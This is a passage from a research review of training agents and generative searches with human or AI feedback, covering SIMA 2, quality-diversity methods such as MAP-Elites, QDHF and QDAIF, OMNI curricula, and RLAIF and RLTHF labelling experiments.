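SIMA 2 had never trained on ASKA, a Viking survival game, and at first it succeeded on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks in the game. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played for at least several hours. However, the scores came from the same Gemini-based reward model used to train it, so some of the gain could be overoptimisation.

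The team's other test in ASKA is harder to explain that way. People guided the agent through the game's sequence of technologies, one instruction at a time. The version that had practised in the full loop got much further than the original and built a shelter within an hour. The team also had SIMA 2 practise in city scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates explorable worlds. Its scores improved on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks, which were set in natural landscapes. Gemini was again the judge.

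SIMA 2 still needs human data. Recordings of people playing make up most of its training data. Without training on gameplay, the small Gemini model succeeded on 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%. Contractors also suggested most of the tasks for an earlier stage of reinforcement learning, in which programs checked the results. The ASKA practice needed no new demonstrations, but it depended on this earlier training. The agent still has difficulty with very long tasks, partly because it remembers only a short stretch of play.

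Later projects have also done without human judges. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare pairs of Minecraft screenshots and trained two networks on its answers. One network scores a single screenshot, and the other judges whether the agent has made progress since a moment earlier, similar to DeepMind's marks. Gemini's labels were right 76% to 82% of the time in the team's tests on four Minecraft tasks.

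| Minecraft task | Success with Gemini's labels | Success with a detailed hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 95% | 38% |
| Shear a sheep | 70% | 67% |
| Hunt a cow | 52% | 58% |
| Fight a spider | 85% | 99% |

Each result averages only three training runs with five test episodes per run, so the small differences mean little. The advantage in milking is large, and it shows that fallible labels can beat a formula even when the goal is clear. *GTAGym* (2026) needs no judges because it checks tasks against the game engine's record of what happened. That works for tasks based on a game's missions, but not for subjective qualities such as a waterfall's beauty, which an engine doesn't record.

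### Which part of the episode deserves the credit?

A preference between two long episodes does not show which moments made one better. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that assigning credit is harder with whole episodes than with short segments. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) gives the example of a robot setting a table. When a reward model was fitted to one overall preference per comparison, its reward jumped near the end of the episode, when the robot had not completed any major step. When people gave separate preferences on qualities they had chosen themselves, the learned reward picked out the placing of the plates, cup and cutlery.

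Both this method and DeepMind's marks get more information from each episode by asking people for more input. Marks also require a rater to recognise progress when it happens. The DeepMind team warned that raters may favour whatever looks good at the time, which could produce short-sighted agents. An agent might avoid a step that raters often mark as a mistake, even when that step is the only way to reach a later goal.

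Liu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, measured a similar problem in Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build a civilisation over hundreds of turns. In about a quarter of the pairs of positions they compared, the position with the higher current score went on to do worse. In the first tenth of the game, this was true of more than half the pairs. Language models choosing the more promising position were right on only 26% to 34% of these misleading pairs, where guessing would get 50%, but on 77% to 82% of the others. Warning the models that visible scores can mislead raised the best models' accuracy on the misleading pairs only to between 32% and 38%.

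The team then saved thousands of positions, had the game's built-in players play each one to the end several times, and trained a small model on the outcomes. This model judged 77.5% of the misleading pairs correctly. The same model trained on a leading language model's preferences stayed below chance, so extra labels from a short-sighted judge would not have solved the problem. In the middle of the game, using the outcome-trained model as a reward improved the agent's final score by 77% more than rewarding it only at the end.

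Liu and colleagues could correct their judge because a game of Freeciv ends with a score. Continuing play from a half-built village house would show the finished house, but someone would still have to decide whether it was good. The study tested only models, so it leaves open how often the same positions would mislead people.

### When there is nothing to choose between

Feedback can only select among things the agent does. For example, an agent that never empties its water bucket never makes a waterfall for judges to prefer. DeepMind found that agents without the initial imitation phase moved at random and talked nonsense, which made it almost impossible to give them useful feedback. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that training on human play helps in Minecraft, where rewards are rare, because people plan ahead. They avoid leaving behind a crafting table that they will need later, for instance,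 and an agent that imitates them picks up some of these habits. According to *GROW* (2026), most vision-language agents for open worlds still depend heavily on imitation.

Weak agents also use up judges' time because many comparisons end in draws. In the 2021 BASALT evaluation, 80% of answers were draws. In 2022 the draw rate was 28% for caves, 31% for waterfalls and 44% for both pens and houses. These judges were ranking finished agents, but anyone labelling videos for training would have watched much the same material. At an 80% draw rate, 100 comparisons produce 20 choices. At 44%, the six house comparisons that fit into a quarter of the BASALT budget would produce three or four.

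Draws probably fell partly because the agents improved. By 2022, VPT had enabled all of them to navigate, and they differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. But the organisers had also replaced a small group of contractors with 65 online workers as judges, who had to explain each choice, and Milani and colleagues acknowledge that this change may have caused the fall.

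Draws may not keep getting rarer as agents improve. The people training the table-setting robot moved from coarse feedback to pickier, more specific criticism as it got better. Two well-built houses in different styles could be as hard to rank as two failed ones, and a judge who calls a draw may like both.

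## How can a search learn from people what counts as different?

A reward model learns nothing from someone who likes two village houses equally. Quality diversity (QD) search can keep both houses, so nobody has to choose, but it needs a rule for telling one kind of solution from another. Researchers have written such rules by hand, derived them from data and, since 2023, fitted them to similarity judgements. In two small tests, a rule fitted to 1,000 judgements or fewer guided the search almost as well as the true rule. Those tests were easy in ways that most open-ended tasks are not, and a harder test with 25,000 judgements gave much weaker results.

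### One winner per cell

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) presents MAP-Elites, the best-known QD algorithm. The user supplies one function that scores a solution's performance and another that describes the solution with a few numbers, called its behaviour descriptor. For a robot design, the performance might be its speed and the descriptor its height and weight. The algorithm divides the range of each descriptor number into intervals to form a grid, then looks for the fastest robot in each cell, such as the fastest tall, heavy robot and the fastest tall, light one.

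The search starts by generating random solutions and putting each in the cell that matches its descriptor. Then, many thousands of times, it picks a filled cell at random, makes a slightly altered copy of the solution there, and measures the copy's performance and descriptor. The copy goes into the cell that matches its descriptor if that cell is empty or if the copy performs better than the solution already there, which it then replaces. The solutions in the grid at any moment make up the archive.

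Solutions compete only within their own cell, so a slow but unusual robot can survive, and altered copies of it may be fast. Mouret and Clune report that MAP-Elites often finds a better top solution than algorithms that search only for the best one, since the path to a good design can pass through poor ones. Some cells stay empty, either because no such robot is physically possible or because the search never finds one.

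Researchers usually judge the archive by its coverage, the share of cells filled, and its QD score, the total performance of all the solutions in it. A large, varied archive is useful when conditions change. For example, a walking robot with a damaged leg can switch to a gait that hardly uses that leg.

The descriptor determines what counts as variety in the search. Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, give the example of a robot pushing an object. If the descriptor is the object's final position, the search will collect many final positions but will not collect different paths to the same position. They also point out that choosing a descriptor takes prior knowledge of the task. It is hard to say which two or three numbers should make up the descriptor for stories about a bear at the beach.

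### Variety without a human definition

Grillotti and Cully's algorithm, AURORA, derives the descriptor from the robot's sensor data, such as camera images or the full path of an object. A network called an autoencoder compresses each recording into a few numbers and is trained to rebuild the recording from them. It can do this well only if the numbers capture the main ways the recordings vary, and AURORA uses these numbers as the descriptor. As the search discovers new behaviour, AURORA retrains the autoencoder on the current archive and recalculates every descriptor. It does this less often as the search goes on, for example at iterations 10, 30, 60 and 100.

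On three simulated robot tasks, AURORA performed about as well as search with hand-written descriptors, and its solutions varied in more ways. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) also found only a very small loss in performance when AURORA's descriptors replaced hand-chosen ones. A search can therefore sometimes work without people defining variety.

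The main variation in the data may still not be the variation people want. Grillotti and Cully (2022), in *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms*, note that AURORA aims to cover everything a robot can do, relevant or not, although the archive has limited room. Their extension, RUDA, records which solutions prove useful for a particular task and stretches the space around them, so that the archive can hold more solutions like them. On a simulated six-legged robot, this produced collections suited to navigating, moving forward fast and doing half-rolls. But RUDA needs a task that shows which solutions are useful, and open-ended problems may not have one.

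*AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) describes behaviour more fully, by how often a policy visits each combination of situation and action, with early steps counting for more. Under standard assumptions, this pattern of visits identifies the policy uniquely. AutoQD turns the pattern into a long list of numbers by applying random cosine functions to the visited combinations and averaging the results. The distance between two policies' lists approximates a standard statistical distance between their patterns. AutoQD then compresses the lists into a few dimensions, keeping the directions in which the policies differ most and giving better policies more weight.

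On six simulated control tasks, AutoQD had a higher QD score than search with hand-written descriptors, even though the score was calculated using those descriptors. For a four-legged robot, the average scores over three runs were about 3.6 million for AutoQD, 1.8 million for the hand-written descriptors, and 0.2 million for the better of two AURORA variants.

Two of the tasks also show what an automatic metric can miss. With a two-legged walker, AutoQD seemed to overemphasise the feet and missed gaits with fully lifted legs. With a running robot called HalfCheetah, it found many slow ways of sliding forward by moving the joints slightly. A person might well have called all these slides one gait and counted leg-lifting as a separate one. The full pattern of visits distinguishes all these behaviours, but compressing it to a few numbers discards most of the differences, and the data alone can't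 show which ones people care about.

### Asking which two are alike

Quality Diversity through Human Feedback (QDHF), introduced by Ding and colleagues in 2023, uses similarity judgements to learn what counts as different. A feature extractor first turns each solution into a list of numbers. In the image experiments, the extractor is CLIP, a pretrained model that relates images to text, and the list has 512 numbers. A projection then reduces the list to two numbers, each a weighted sum of the originals. These two numbers, written z, give the solution's position on a flat map. QDHF learns only the weights in the projection.

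To learn them, it uses people's answers about whether the second or the third of three solutions is more like the first. If the answer is the second, training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

max(0, m + D(z1, z2) − D(z1, z3)),

where D is the distance between two solutions on the map and m is a fixed margin. Suppose the margin is 0.5, the second solution is 0.8 from the first and the third is 1.0 from it. The map has the order right, but the loss is 0.5 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 0.3, because the third solution isn't far enough away. If training moves the third solution out to 1.5, the sum becomes −0.2, the loss is zero, and this answer has no further effect. If the two distances had been the wrong way round, with the second solution at 1.0 and the third at 0.8, the loss would have been 0.7.

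Nobody has to name the map's two dimensions, but they are sometimes recognisable. On a map of pictures of a bear in a national park, the bears got smaller along one axis, and the landscape changed from rocky to green along the other.

MAP-Elites then divides the map into cells and searches as usual. To keep the map up to date, QDHF collects judgements in four equal batches, at the start of the search and after 10%, 25% and 50% of it. Each batch covers solutions from the current archive. QDHF then refits the projection to all the judgements so far and sorts the existing solutions into the new cells. The simpler version, QDHF-Base, collects all its judgements at the start.

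### Finding solutions and keeping them

Ding and colleagues first tested QDHF on two tasks where the true measure of difference was known. In one, a simulated arm with ten joints had to reach as many positions as possible while keeping its joint angles similar. In the other, a small robot had to reach as many places in a maze as possible. The true descriptor was the final position of the arm's tip or of the robot. A program simulated the judgements by always choosing the solution whose position was nearer. QDHF used 1,000 judgements for the arm and 200 for the maze.

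Each method received two QD scores, both based on true positions and scaled from 0 to 100. One counted every solution the search found, and the other counted only those left in its archive at the end.

| Method | Arm, all found | Arm, final archive | Maze, all found | Maze, final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURORA (best variant in each column) | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |
| QDHF-Base | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
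| QDHF | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| QD with the true descriptor | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

QDHF found nearly as much as the search with the true descriptor, but it kept less. When a learned map puts two distant positions in the same cell, the search discards one of them. In the maze, QDHF lost almost half its score this way, and its final archive was no better than those of the simpler methods. The learned map still looked reasonable, like a rotated plan of the maze.

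The archive score matters more for open-ended tasks. The researchers could recover the discarded solutions because they knew the true positions and could re-sort every solution by them. Someone collecting stories or house designs would have no true descriptor to sort by and would have to rely on the archive. QDHF's 200 judgements did not improve the archive score in the maze.

The scores also help separate the effect of the judgements from the effect of refitting. One version of AURORA fits its autoencoder once, and another keeps refitting it. On the arm task, refitting raised AURORA's score for all solutions found from 38.5 to 53.0. On the same measure, QDHF-Base scored 54.5, and QDHF, which uses the same number of judgements but refits, scored 72.5. Judgements and refitting each added roughly 15 to 20 points. In the maze, refitting helped both methods, but judgements without refitting added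 nothing. Even with refitting, QDHF led AURORA by only two points, about as much as the results varied between runs.

Ding and colleagues also tested QDHF on the arm with some of the answers reversed. Reversing 5% made almost no difference. Reversing 20% lowered the score for all solutions from 72.5 to 62.6 and the archive score from 56.4 to 35.4, but both were still higher than QDHF-Base achieved with perfect answers. The reversed answers were chosen at random, so they tended to cancel out. If most people judged by colour when the user cared about shape, their mistakes would all push the map in the same direction, and the test gives little evidence of how QDHF would perform then.

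### Why so few judgements were enough

The features make the small number of judgements less surprising. For the arm, the extractor adds up the joint angles from the base outwards and takes the sine and cosine of each running total, which gives 20 numbers. The tip's position is exactly a weighted sum of these numbers, with the lengths of the arm's segments as the weights. In the maze, the features are the robot's x and y coordinates at every step, and the true descriptor is the last pair.

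In both tasks, then, QDHF's projection could represent the correct map exactly. The judgements were needed only to identify that map, which for the arm meant setting about 40 weights. AURORA received the same features, so the comparison between the methods is fair. But the experiments don't show how many judgements a search needs when nobody knows which features matter.

Wang, Xue and colleagues developed the same basic idea independently and posted their paper, *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023), eight days before Ding and colleagues posted theirs. In their method, DivHF, people see three solutions and choose which two are most alike and which two are most different. DivHF then applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the similarities between solutions, whereas RLHF applies it to rewards.

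The team tested DivHF on four simulated walking and running robots. The true descriptor was the share of time each foot spent on the ground, and a network had to learn it from recordings of the robot's movements. A program answered 25,000 questions for each robot. The team also ran the same system with QDHF's loss and with an autoencoder that used no judgements. The table gives each QD score as a percentage of the score the search reached with the true descriptor.

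| Robot | Autoencoder | QDHF's loss | DivHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 29% | 31% | 33% |
| Walker2D | 30% | 53% | 50% |
| Ant | 3% | 33% | 35% |
| Humanoid | 40% | 29% | 48% |

Judgements helped a great deal with two of the robots and hardly at all with HalfCheetah. For the humanoid, QDHF's loss did worse than an autoencoder that used no human judgements. These results only partly test QDHF, because the team fitted each metric once, before the search, and left out the refitting that helped so much on the arm. Still, they suggest that the number of judgements needed can rise quickly when the useful features aren't supplied. Training on 10,000 questions instead of 25,000 made the metric less accurate, and Wang and colleagues list the need for so many as a limitation. At five seconds each, 25,000 questions would take one person about 35 hours, and watching three robots walk would probably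 take longer than five seconds.

### Pictures judged by real people

Ding and colleagues' image experiment is closer to an open-ended task, and the researchers had no true descriptor for it. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, makes a picture from a written prompt and a block of random numbers. QDHF searched for blocks that would produce good, varied pictures for the same prompt, using CLIP to score how well each picture matched the prompt.

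A model called DreamSim, rather than people, supplied the 10,000 judgements used during the search. To train it, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (*DreamSim*, 2023) used Stable Diffusion to generate 100,000 sets of three pictures and asked online workers which of two pictures was more like the third. They ran up to ten rounds of questions and dropped any set on which people disagreed. The resulting dataset, NIGHTS, contains 20,019 sets with an average of about seven unanimous votes each, or about 140,000 votes, not counting those on the discarded sets.

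The full version of DreamSim, which combines three pretrained vision models, predicts the human choice 96% of the time on this data. QDHF used a smaller version based on one of the three, DINO. DINO matched the human choice about 90% of the time before any training on human judgements, so much of DreamSim's agreement with people comes from pretraining.

The baseline was Stable Diffusion alone, which generated the same number of pictures at random and kept those with the highest CLIP scores. On 100 simple prompts, QDHF's pictures had similar CLIP scores (68.5 against 67.6) but were farther apart on average (0.517 against 0.405). Choosing random numbers that were far apart raised the baseline's average distance only to 0.412. But DreamSim both guided QDHF's search and measured these distances, so QDHF was almost bound to do well on them.

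Ding and colleagues therefore asked people to compare sets of pictures without knowing which method had made them. They collected 50 answers for each of the 100 simple prompts and each of 100 prompts that described two objects, such as "a brown car and a red clock".

| Question | QDHF | Stable Diffusion alone | Couldn't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which set do you prefer? | 58.4% | 31.9% | 9.7% |
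| Which set is more diverse? | 66.7% | 24.8% | 8.6% |
| Which set matches a two-object prompt more accurately? | 52.8% | 40.6% | 6.4% |

People also saw the extra variety when asked about diversity, which largely resolves the concern that the measurement was circular. Their answers also show that a map learned from a stand-in for people can capture differences that people notice. This partly addresses the objection that the arm and maze judgements were simulated, but it doesn't show how well QDHF would work with people answering during the search. The result also shows that the method doesn't depend on features that practically contain the answer, as the maze features did. CLIP's features are general, though they come from a very large amount of pretraining.

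On two-object prompts, the CLIP scores were almost identical, at 71.8 for QDHF and 71.6 for the baseline. Stable Diffusion often gives an object the wrong colour, for instance by making both the clock and the car red when only the clock should be, and the CLIP score often doesn't reflect the mistake. A more varied set is more likely to include a correct picture, so variety can make up for some of the flaws in a quality score.

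People didn't always prefer the more diverse pictures. For the prompt "a photo of an astronaut riding a horse on mars", most users found QDHF's pictures more diverse than the baseline's, but more than half preferred the baseline's. Some said they liked pictures that focused more on the subject.

It is harder to tell how much of the advantage came from the search. In Ding and colleagues' examples, the baseline's grid shows its highest-scoring pictures, while QDHF's grid samples evenly from across its archive. Even sampling makes a set look varied however the pictures were produced, and neither version of the baseline chose its final pictures for variety. Comparing QDHF with a much simpler baseline, which used DreamSim to pick 16 different-looking pictures from its random ones, would have shown whether the search added anything.

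### What the comparison with RLHF would need

The user study also doesn't show whether QDHF needs less human feedback than RLHF, because Ding and colleagues didn't train an RLHF system on the same amount of feedback. They compared QDHF with AURORA, QD using the true descriptor, and random sampling. They discuss RLHF mainly as motivation, arguing that training on average preferences is poorly suited to tasks that call for varied answers.

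Every QDHF experiment also used a ready-made quality score, whereas RLHF has to learn one. The score was the evenness of the joint angles, the maze's reward or the match between a picture and its prompt. For a short story, the score might have to come from a reward model. The search would then need preference labels too, and would be open to overoptimisation in every cell.

### Can the method scale?

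Ding and colleagues conclude that QDHF has "good scalability towards more complex tasks", for two reasons. They say developers can anticipate its performance by checking how well the learned metric predicts judgements it wasn't trained on. They also say a preference model trained on a fixed amount of human work can supply the judgements.

The evidence for the first claim comes from the robot arm, where the QD score rose as the researchers increased the number of judgements. The score also closely followed the metric's accuracy on a separate set of answers. A developer could therefore hold back some judgements, check the metric's accuracy on them as new ones came in, and stop paying for labels when accuracy levelled off.

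Wang and colleagues' results suggest that accuracy is a less dependable guide when methods differ. They measured how often each metric ranked all three pairs in a set correctly by similarity, which guessing would achieve one time in six. On HalfCheetah, DivHF did this 56% of the time and a stripped-down version 35%, yet the stripped-down version had a QD score of about 1.37 million, against 0.85 million for DivHF. On the humanoid, QDHF's loss predicted judgements better than the autoencoder, 31% to 25%, but led to a lower QD score. Accuracy and QD score are related, since the methods' average rankings on the two were similar across all four robots, but a developer choosing between methods for a new task couldn't safely rely on accuracy alone.

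In open-ended tasks, test questions can become outdated, as training labels do. If the search later finds something new, such as the first story told from the seal's point of view, the old questions won't test whether the map places it sensibly.

Two dimensions may also be too few. Ding and colleagues argue that compressing everything into two numbers forces the metric to keep only the information that helps predict people's answers. But stories can differ in plot, tone, characters, setting and style, and two dimensions can't keep all of these separate. Each added dimension multiplies the number of cells in a grid. With 50 intervals per dimension, as in the arm experiment, two dimensions make 2,500 cells, three make 125,000 and five make more than 312 million. When Wang and colleagues doubled the number of dimensions, the metric became more accurate, but they warn that a space with too many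 dimensions is hard for QD algorithms to search.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) explain in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* that fixing the number of cells doesn't solve the problem, because the cells become so large that a small change to a solution rarely moves it into a new one. Their algorithm, SQUAD, doesn't use cells. It improves a group of solutions together and penalises pairs that are both good and close to each other, which spreads the group out. They tested it on image generation with seven dimensions of difference. SQUAD must be able to calculate how a small change to a solution would affect each measure of quality and difference. Learned networks usually allow this, so SQUAD might work with a metric fitted to human judgements, but the image tests used CLIP and written descriptions of qualities such as age and hair length.

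The case for using a preference model in place of labellers is stronger, at least for pictures. DreamSim supplied all the similarity judgements in the image search, and people liked the results. But the conditions suited DreamSim. Fu and colleagues had generated its training pictures with an earlier version of Stable Diffusion, from prompts of the form "An image of a <category>", and most of QDHF's simple prompts had the same form. Even then, QDHF produced day and night scenes but little other visible variety for the prompt "an image of urban downtown". Ding and colleagues think this is probably because DreamSim doesn't generalise well to different kinds of cityscape.

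Fu and colleagues' dataset is also limited by how they built it. They wanted instinctive, shared judgements, so they kept only the sets on which everyone agreed, about a fifth of the total. A model trained on the judgements they discarded might look quite different. Whether a sad story about a lonely bear is more like a funny story about the same bear or a sad story about a whale depends on who is asked and why, so Fu and colleagues would have discarded that comparison. Wang and colleagues leave such disagreements to future work.

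A fixed set of human answers can guide many searches within the domain it covers, but a new domain needs another set or a more general judge. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* uses a language model as the more general judge for creative writing, to evaluate both the quality and the diversity of the texts.

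## Can a pretrained model supply the judgements?

Researchers have used pretrained models to rate texts, sort them by kind, choose what an agent should practise and pick the better of two replies. For short summaries and everyday conversation, people like systems trained on AI labels about as much as those trained on human labels. The evidence from open-ended search is weaker, because another model usually judges the results. People still decide most of what the models look for.

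### Rating stories about a spy and a politician

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* presents QDAIF, a version of MAP-Elites. In one experiment, QDAIF searched for short stories about a spy and a politician, ranging from romance to horror. It prompts a language model with stories from its archive to write another like them. A second model then answers two questions about the new story. The first is, in effect, whether it is a good story on the topic, and the relative probability of "yes" and "no" becomes the quality score. The second is whether it is romance or horror, and the relative probability of those answers places the story in one of 20 cells.

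After 2,000 steps, QDAIF had a higher QD score than four simpler methods, including reusing one fixed prompt and searching for quality alone. But the same model had guided the search and produced the score, so the researchers also used human readers. Six co-authors and colleagues read 140 texts without knowing which method had produced them. Two people read each text.

The readers put each text into one of three categories, such as romance, horror or neither. Two readers chose the same category 73% of the time, and the model agreed with a reader equally often, so it was about as reliable as another person at this coarse sorting. When both readers agreed, the model matched them 82% of the time.

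The model was less reliable at judging quality. Readers' ratings rose with its scores at first, but among texts that it scored above 0.995 out of 1, the two were no longer related. A search for high scores ends up in that range. The researchers suspect that some texts contained phrases that raised the model's score but did not appeal to readers, which would be a case of overoptimisation.

The readers' ratings also showed a much smaller advantage for QDAIF. Its QD score calculated from those ratings was 0.772, against 0.767 for the fixed prompt, and readers rated the fixed prompt's texts slightly higher on average (4.1 out of 5, against 3.9). Readers saw only five texts per method on each topic, picked from across the range of categories, so their ratings were a poor test of how many cells each method could fill. Still, the ratings give little reason to think that readers would notice the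 lead that the model measured.

Some pretrained measures are much easier to exploit. One experiment replaced the model's answers with distances between texts in an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers. The highest-scoring opinion pieces came to resemble the phrase that defined the target, "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". Readers rated these texts 1.7 out of 5, against 3.2 for texts from QDAIF, with the rest of the setup unchanged.

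QDAIF also needs people to name the kinds of variety they want. When it was used to generate stories that differed in whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many of the stories neglected how the two characters interacted. In a later experiment, GPT-4 sorted poems by form and tone, using a written list of five forms and five tones. A version of QDAIF that aimed for a chosen form and tone did about as well as asking GPT-4 for poems with random combinations of form and tone from the list, so the list itself may have provided much of the variety.

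### Choosing what an agent should learn next

An agent that learns indefinitely needs a supply of tasks, and most possible tasks are either too hard or pointless. A common solution is to choose tasks by learning progress, which is how much the agent's success rate is changing. This filters out tasks that the agent has mastered or can't yet do at all. It doesn't exclude trivial variations, so an agent in a kitchen could keep learning new arrangements of the cutlery forever.

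*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) adds a language model to judge what people would find interesting. The model receives a prompt that describes the environment and lists the tasks the agent already does well, and it predicts which others would be interesting to learn next. Each task starts with a weight based on its learning progress. If the model classifies a task as boring, the system multiplies that task's weight by 0.001. The system then scales all the weights to add up to one.

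One of the test environments, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft called Crafter, had 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood. If the agent were progressing equally on all 105, choosing tasks by learning progress alone would give the interesting ones 14% of its practice. Correctly marking the boring tasks would raise that share to more than 99%.

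| Environment | Random tasks | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 4 tasks learned | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The numbers are medians of ten runs. In Crafter, OMNI learned more tasks even when the count included the boring ones, perhaps because skills learned on the main tasks carried over to their variations.

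The kitchen result is harder to interpret because GPT-4 invented OMNI's tasks and wrote the code that checked them, while the other two methods practised randomly generated tasks. One of GPT-4's suggestions was to pick up a knife, whereas a random task might be to break an egg, put a potato in the sink and slice the bread. The researchers tested agents only on tasks that had come up in training, so OMNI's lead may partly reflect easier tasks.

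The test of the model's judgement was also limited. Zhang and colleagues built an oracle with predefined labels for which tasks were interesting, and OMNI did almost as well as a system that used it. So the model could identify collecting five pieces of wood as a minor variation on collecting one. But the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were boring, and they did not compare the model's choices with those of a group of people.

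In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), the model proposes a task for a simulated robot and writes the code for the environment and the reward. It then compares the task with similar ones in an archive and discards it if it isn't interesting enough. In one run, agents learned 16 of the tasks and failed at six, and the model rejected one as uninteresting. After the agents failed to push a box onto a moving platform, the model proposed platform tasks with no box.

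Removing either the archive or the requests for interesting tasks made the tasks less varied, as measured by a text-embedding model. It also lowered the number of new tasks that were both solved and interesting, but a language model decided which ones were interesting, the same weakness as in SIMA 2's practice scores. Faldor and colleagues also had 50 people judge whether the robot had succeeded, and they agreed with the program that checked success 72.7% of the time. They did not judge whether the tasks were worth doing.

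### Replacing the users of Picbreeder

Picbreeder allows a more direct comparison. From 2008 to about 2016, users of the website evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from a screen of small variations. They could start from one another's published pictures and had no set goal. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) put Gemini 2.5 Pro in the users' place for 2,000 sessions, with little guidance about what to look for.

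The model found recognisable objects nearly as well as people had, but its pictures were less varied. On a measure of how widely the pictures spread in an embedding space, the human collection scored 0.681, the model's 0.614 and random choice 0.612. The model published dozens of slight variations on the same fox and fishbone shapes and kept starting from the same pictures. When random choices replaced many of its selections, it still clearly selected some pictures more often than others. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did worse.

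Giving the model any of 1,000 personalities raised the spread to 0.665, close to the human level. However, between 10% and 20% of the collection was then noisy patterns with no recognisable subject. The measure counted these as variety, although people might not. Earle and colleagues themselves found the human pictures more evocative, but they did not ask independent raters.

A more recent system, *QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026), also leaves the judgement of novelty to a model. It searches for varied recommendations, each pairing an existing item with a reason for choosing it. For example, it might recommend that Disney buy a particular company and explain why. Claude Sonnet 5 writes the reasons, and GPT-5.6 Terra scores each recommendation and decides whether it is new compared with its three nearest neighbours in the archive. A recommendation that isn't new can still replace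 its nearest neighbour if GPT-5.6 prefers it.

The full method tends to pick items that look promising or differ from those already covered, and it bases new reasons on earlier ones. For Disney, its recommendations averaged 2.91 out of 10, compared with 2.40 for a version that picked companies at random and wrote each reason from scratch. The full method also did better in most of the other tests with GPT-5.6 as the judge.

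For children's books, Ishida and colleagues had real ratings from readers, and the advantage disappeared. The two versions averaged 4.15 and 4.17 stars for one reader and 4.12 and 4.19 for the other. The full method kept more recommendations at about the same rating, 244 against 222 for the first reader. But a reader's rating of a book doesn't depend on the reason given for recommending it, so the ratings can't show whether the full method finds better reasons, and no other human judgement in the study shows this either.

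### Training on AI labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024; first published in 2023) directly compared labels from a model with labels from people for training language models, using Google's PaLM 2 models. The largest PaLM 2 model read two replies, explained which was better and gave each a probability of being the better one. It did this twice, with the replies in opposite orders, because models tend to favour a reply for its position. The label was the average of the two results, so a reply given 70% in first place and 50% in second was labelled 60%. The team trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a small PaLM 2 model. They then repeated the training with human labels.

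Human raters preferred the model trained on AI labels to the untrained baseline 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful conversation. For the model trained on human labels, the figures were 73% and 64%. When raters compared the two trained models directly, they chose the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful conversation. In conversations that invited harmful replies, they rated 88% of that model's replies harmless, against 76% for the model trained on human labels and 64% for the baseline.

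The judge didn't have to be larger than the model being trained. With a small PaLM 2 model as the judge, people preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time. Another version left out the reward model and had the small judge score every new output from 1 to 10 during training, which raised the figure to 74%. This also avoids stale labels, because the judge scores the model's current outputs.

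These are strong results for AI labels, but the tasks were short and fairly conventional. A person can compare two summaries of a Reddit post in about a minute, and people have written plenty about what makes a summary good. On another dataset of human preferences, neither AI nor human labels brought a meaningful improvement after Lee and colleagues corrected for reply length.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

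*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses AI labels for most comparisons and human labels for those the AI probably got wrong. GPT-4o first labels every pair of replies, and a reward model is trained on its labels. If the reward model scores the labelled winner much higher than the loser, the label fits the general pattern and is probably right. The label is suspect if the model scores the two about equally or scores the loser higher.

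The system automatically reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly and sends the next most doubtful group to people. It then trains a new reward model on the human labels, which get extra weight, and on the AI labels that seem reliable. After several rounds, the latest reward model labels the whole dataset, and the language model trains on the result.

| Source of labels | Conversation: win rate over baseline | Summaries: win rate over baseline |
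|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People alone | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF used 6% of the human labels for conversation and 7% for summaries, and slightly outperformed full human labelling on both. Xu and colleagues think this is because human labels contain mistakes, which their method partly filters out. But the win rates are based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judgements. People might not have noticed a two-point lead, or might have preferred the version trained entirely on human labels.

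The table also shows why it matters which labels people check. GPT-4o matched the human preference in the conversation data about 75% of the time, so about one label in four was wrong by that standard. If people relabeled a random 6% of the pairs, they would correct only about 1.5% of all the labels.

### How many mistakes can training tolerate?

GPT-4o's labels were only slightly more accurate for summaries, at 79%, than for conversation. Yet training on them worked nearly as well as training on human labels for summaries and brought no improvement for conversation. The error rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of how well training will go.

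It probably matters more whether the mistakes are scattered, like the randomly reversed answers that QDHF handled, or follow a pattern. If a judge always prefers the longer or more confident reply, the reward model will learn that preference.

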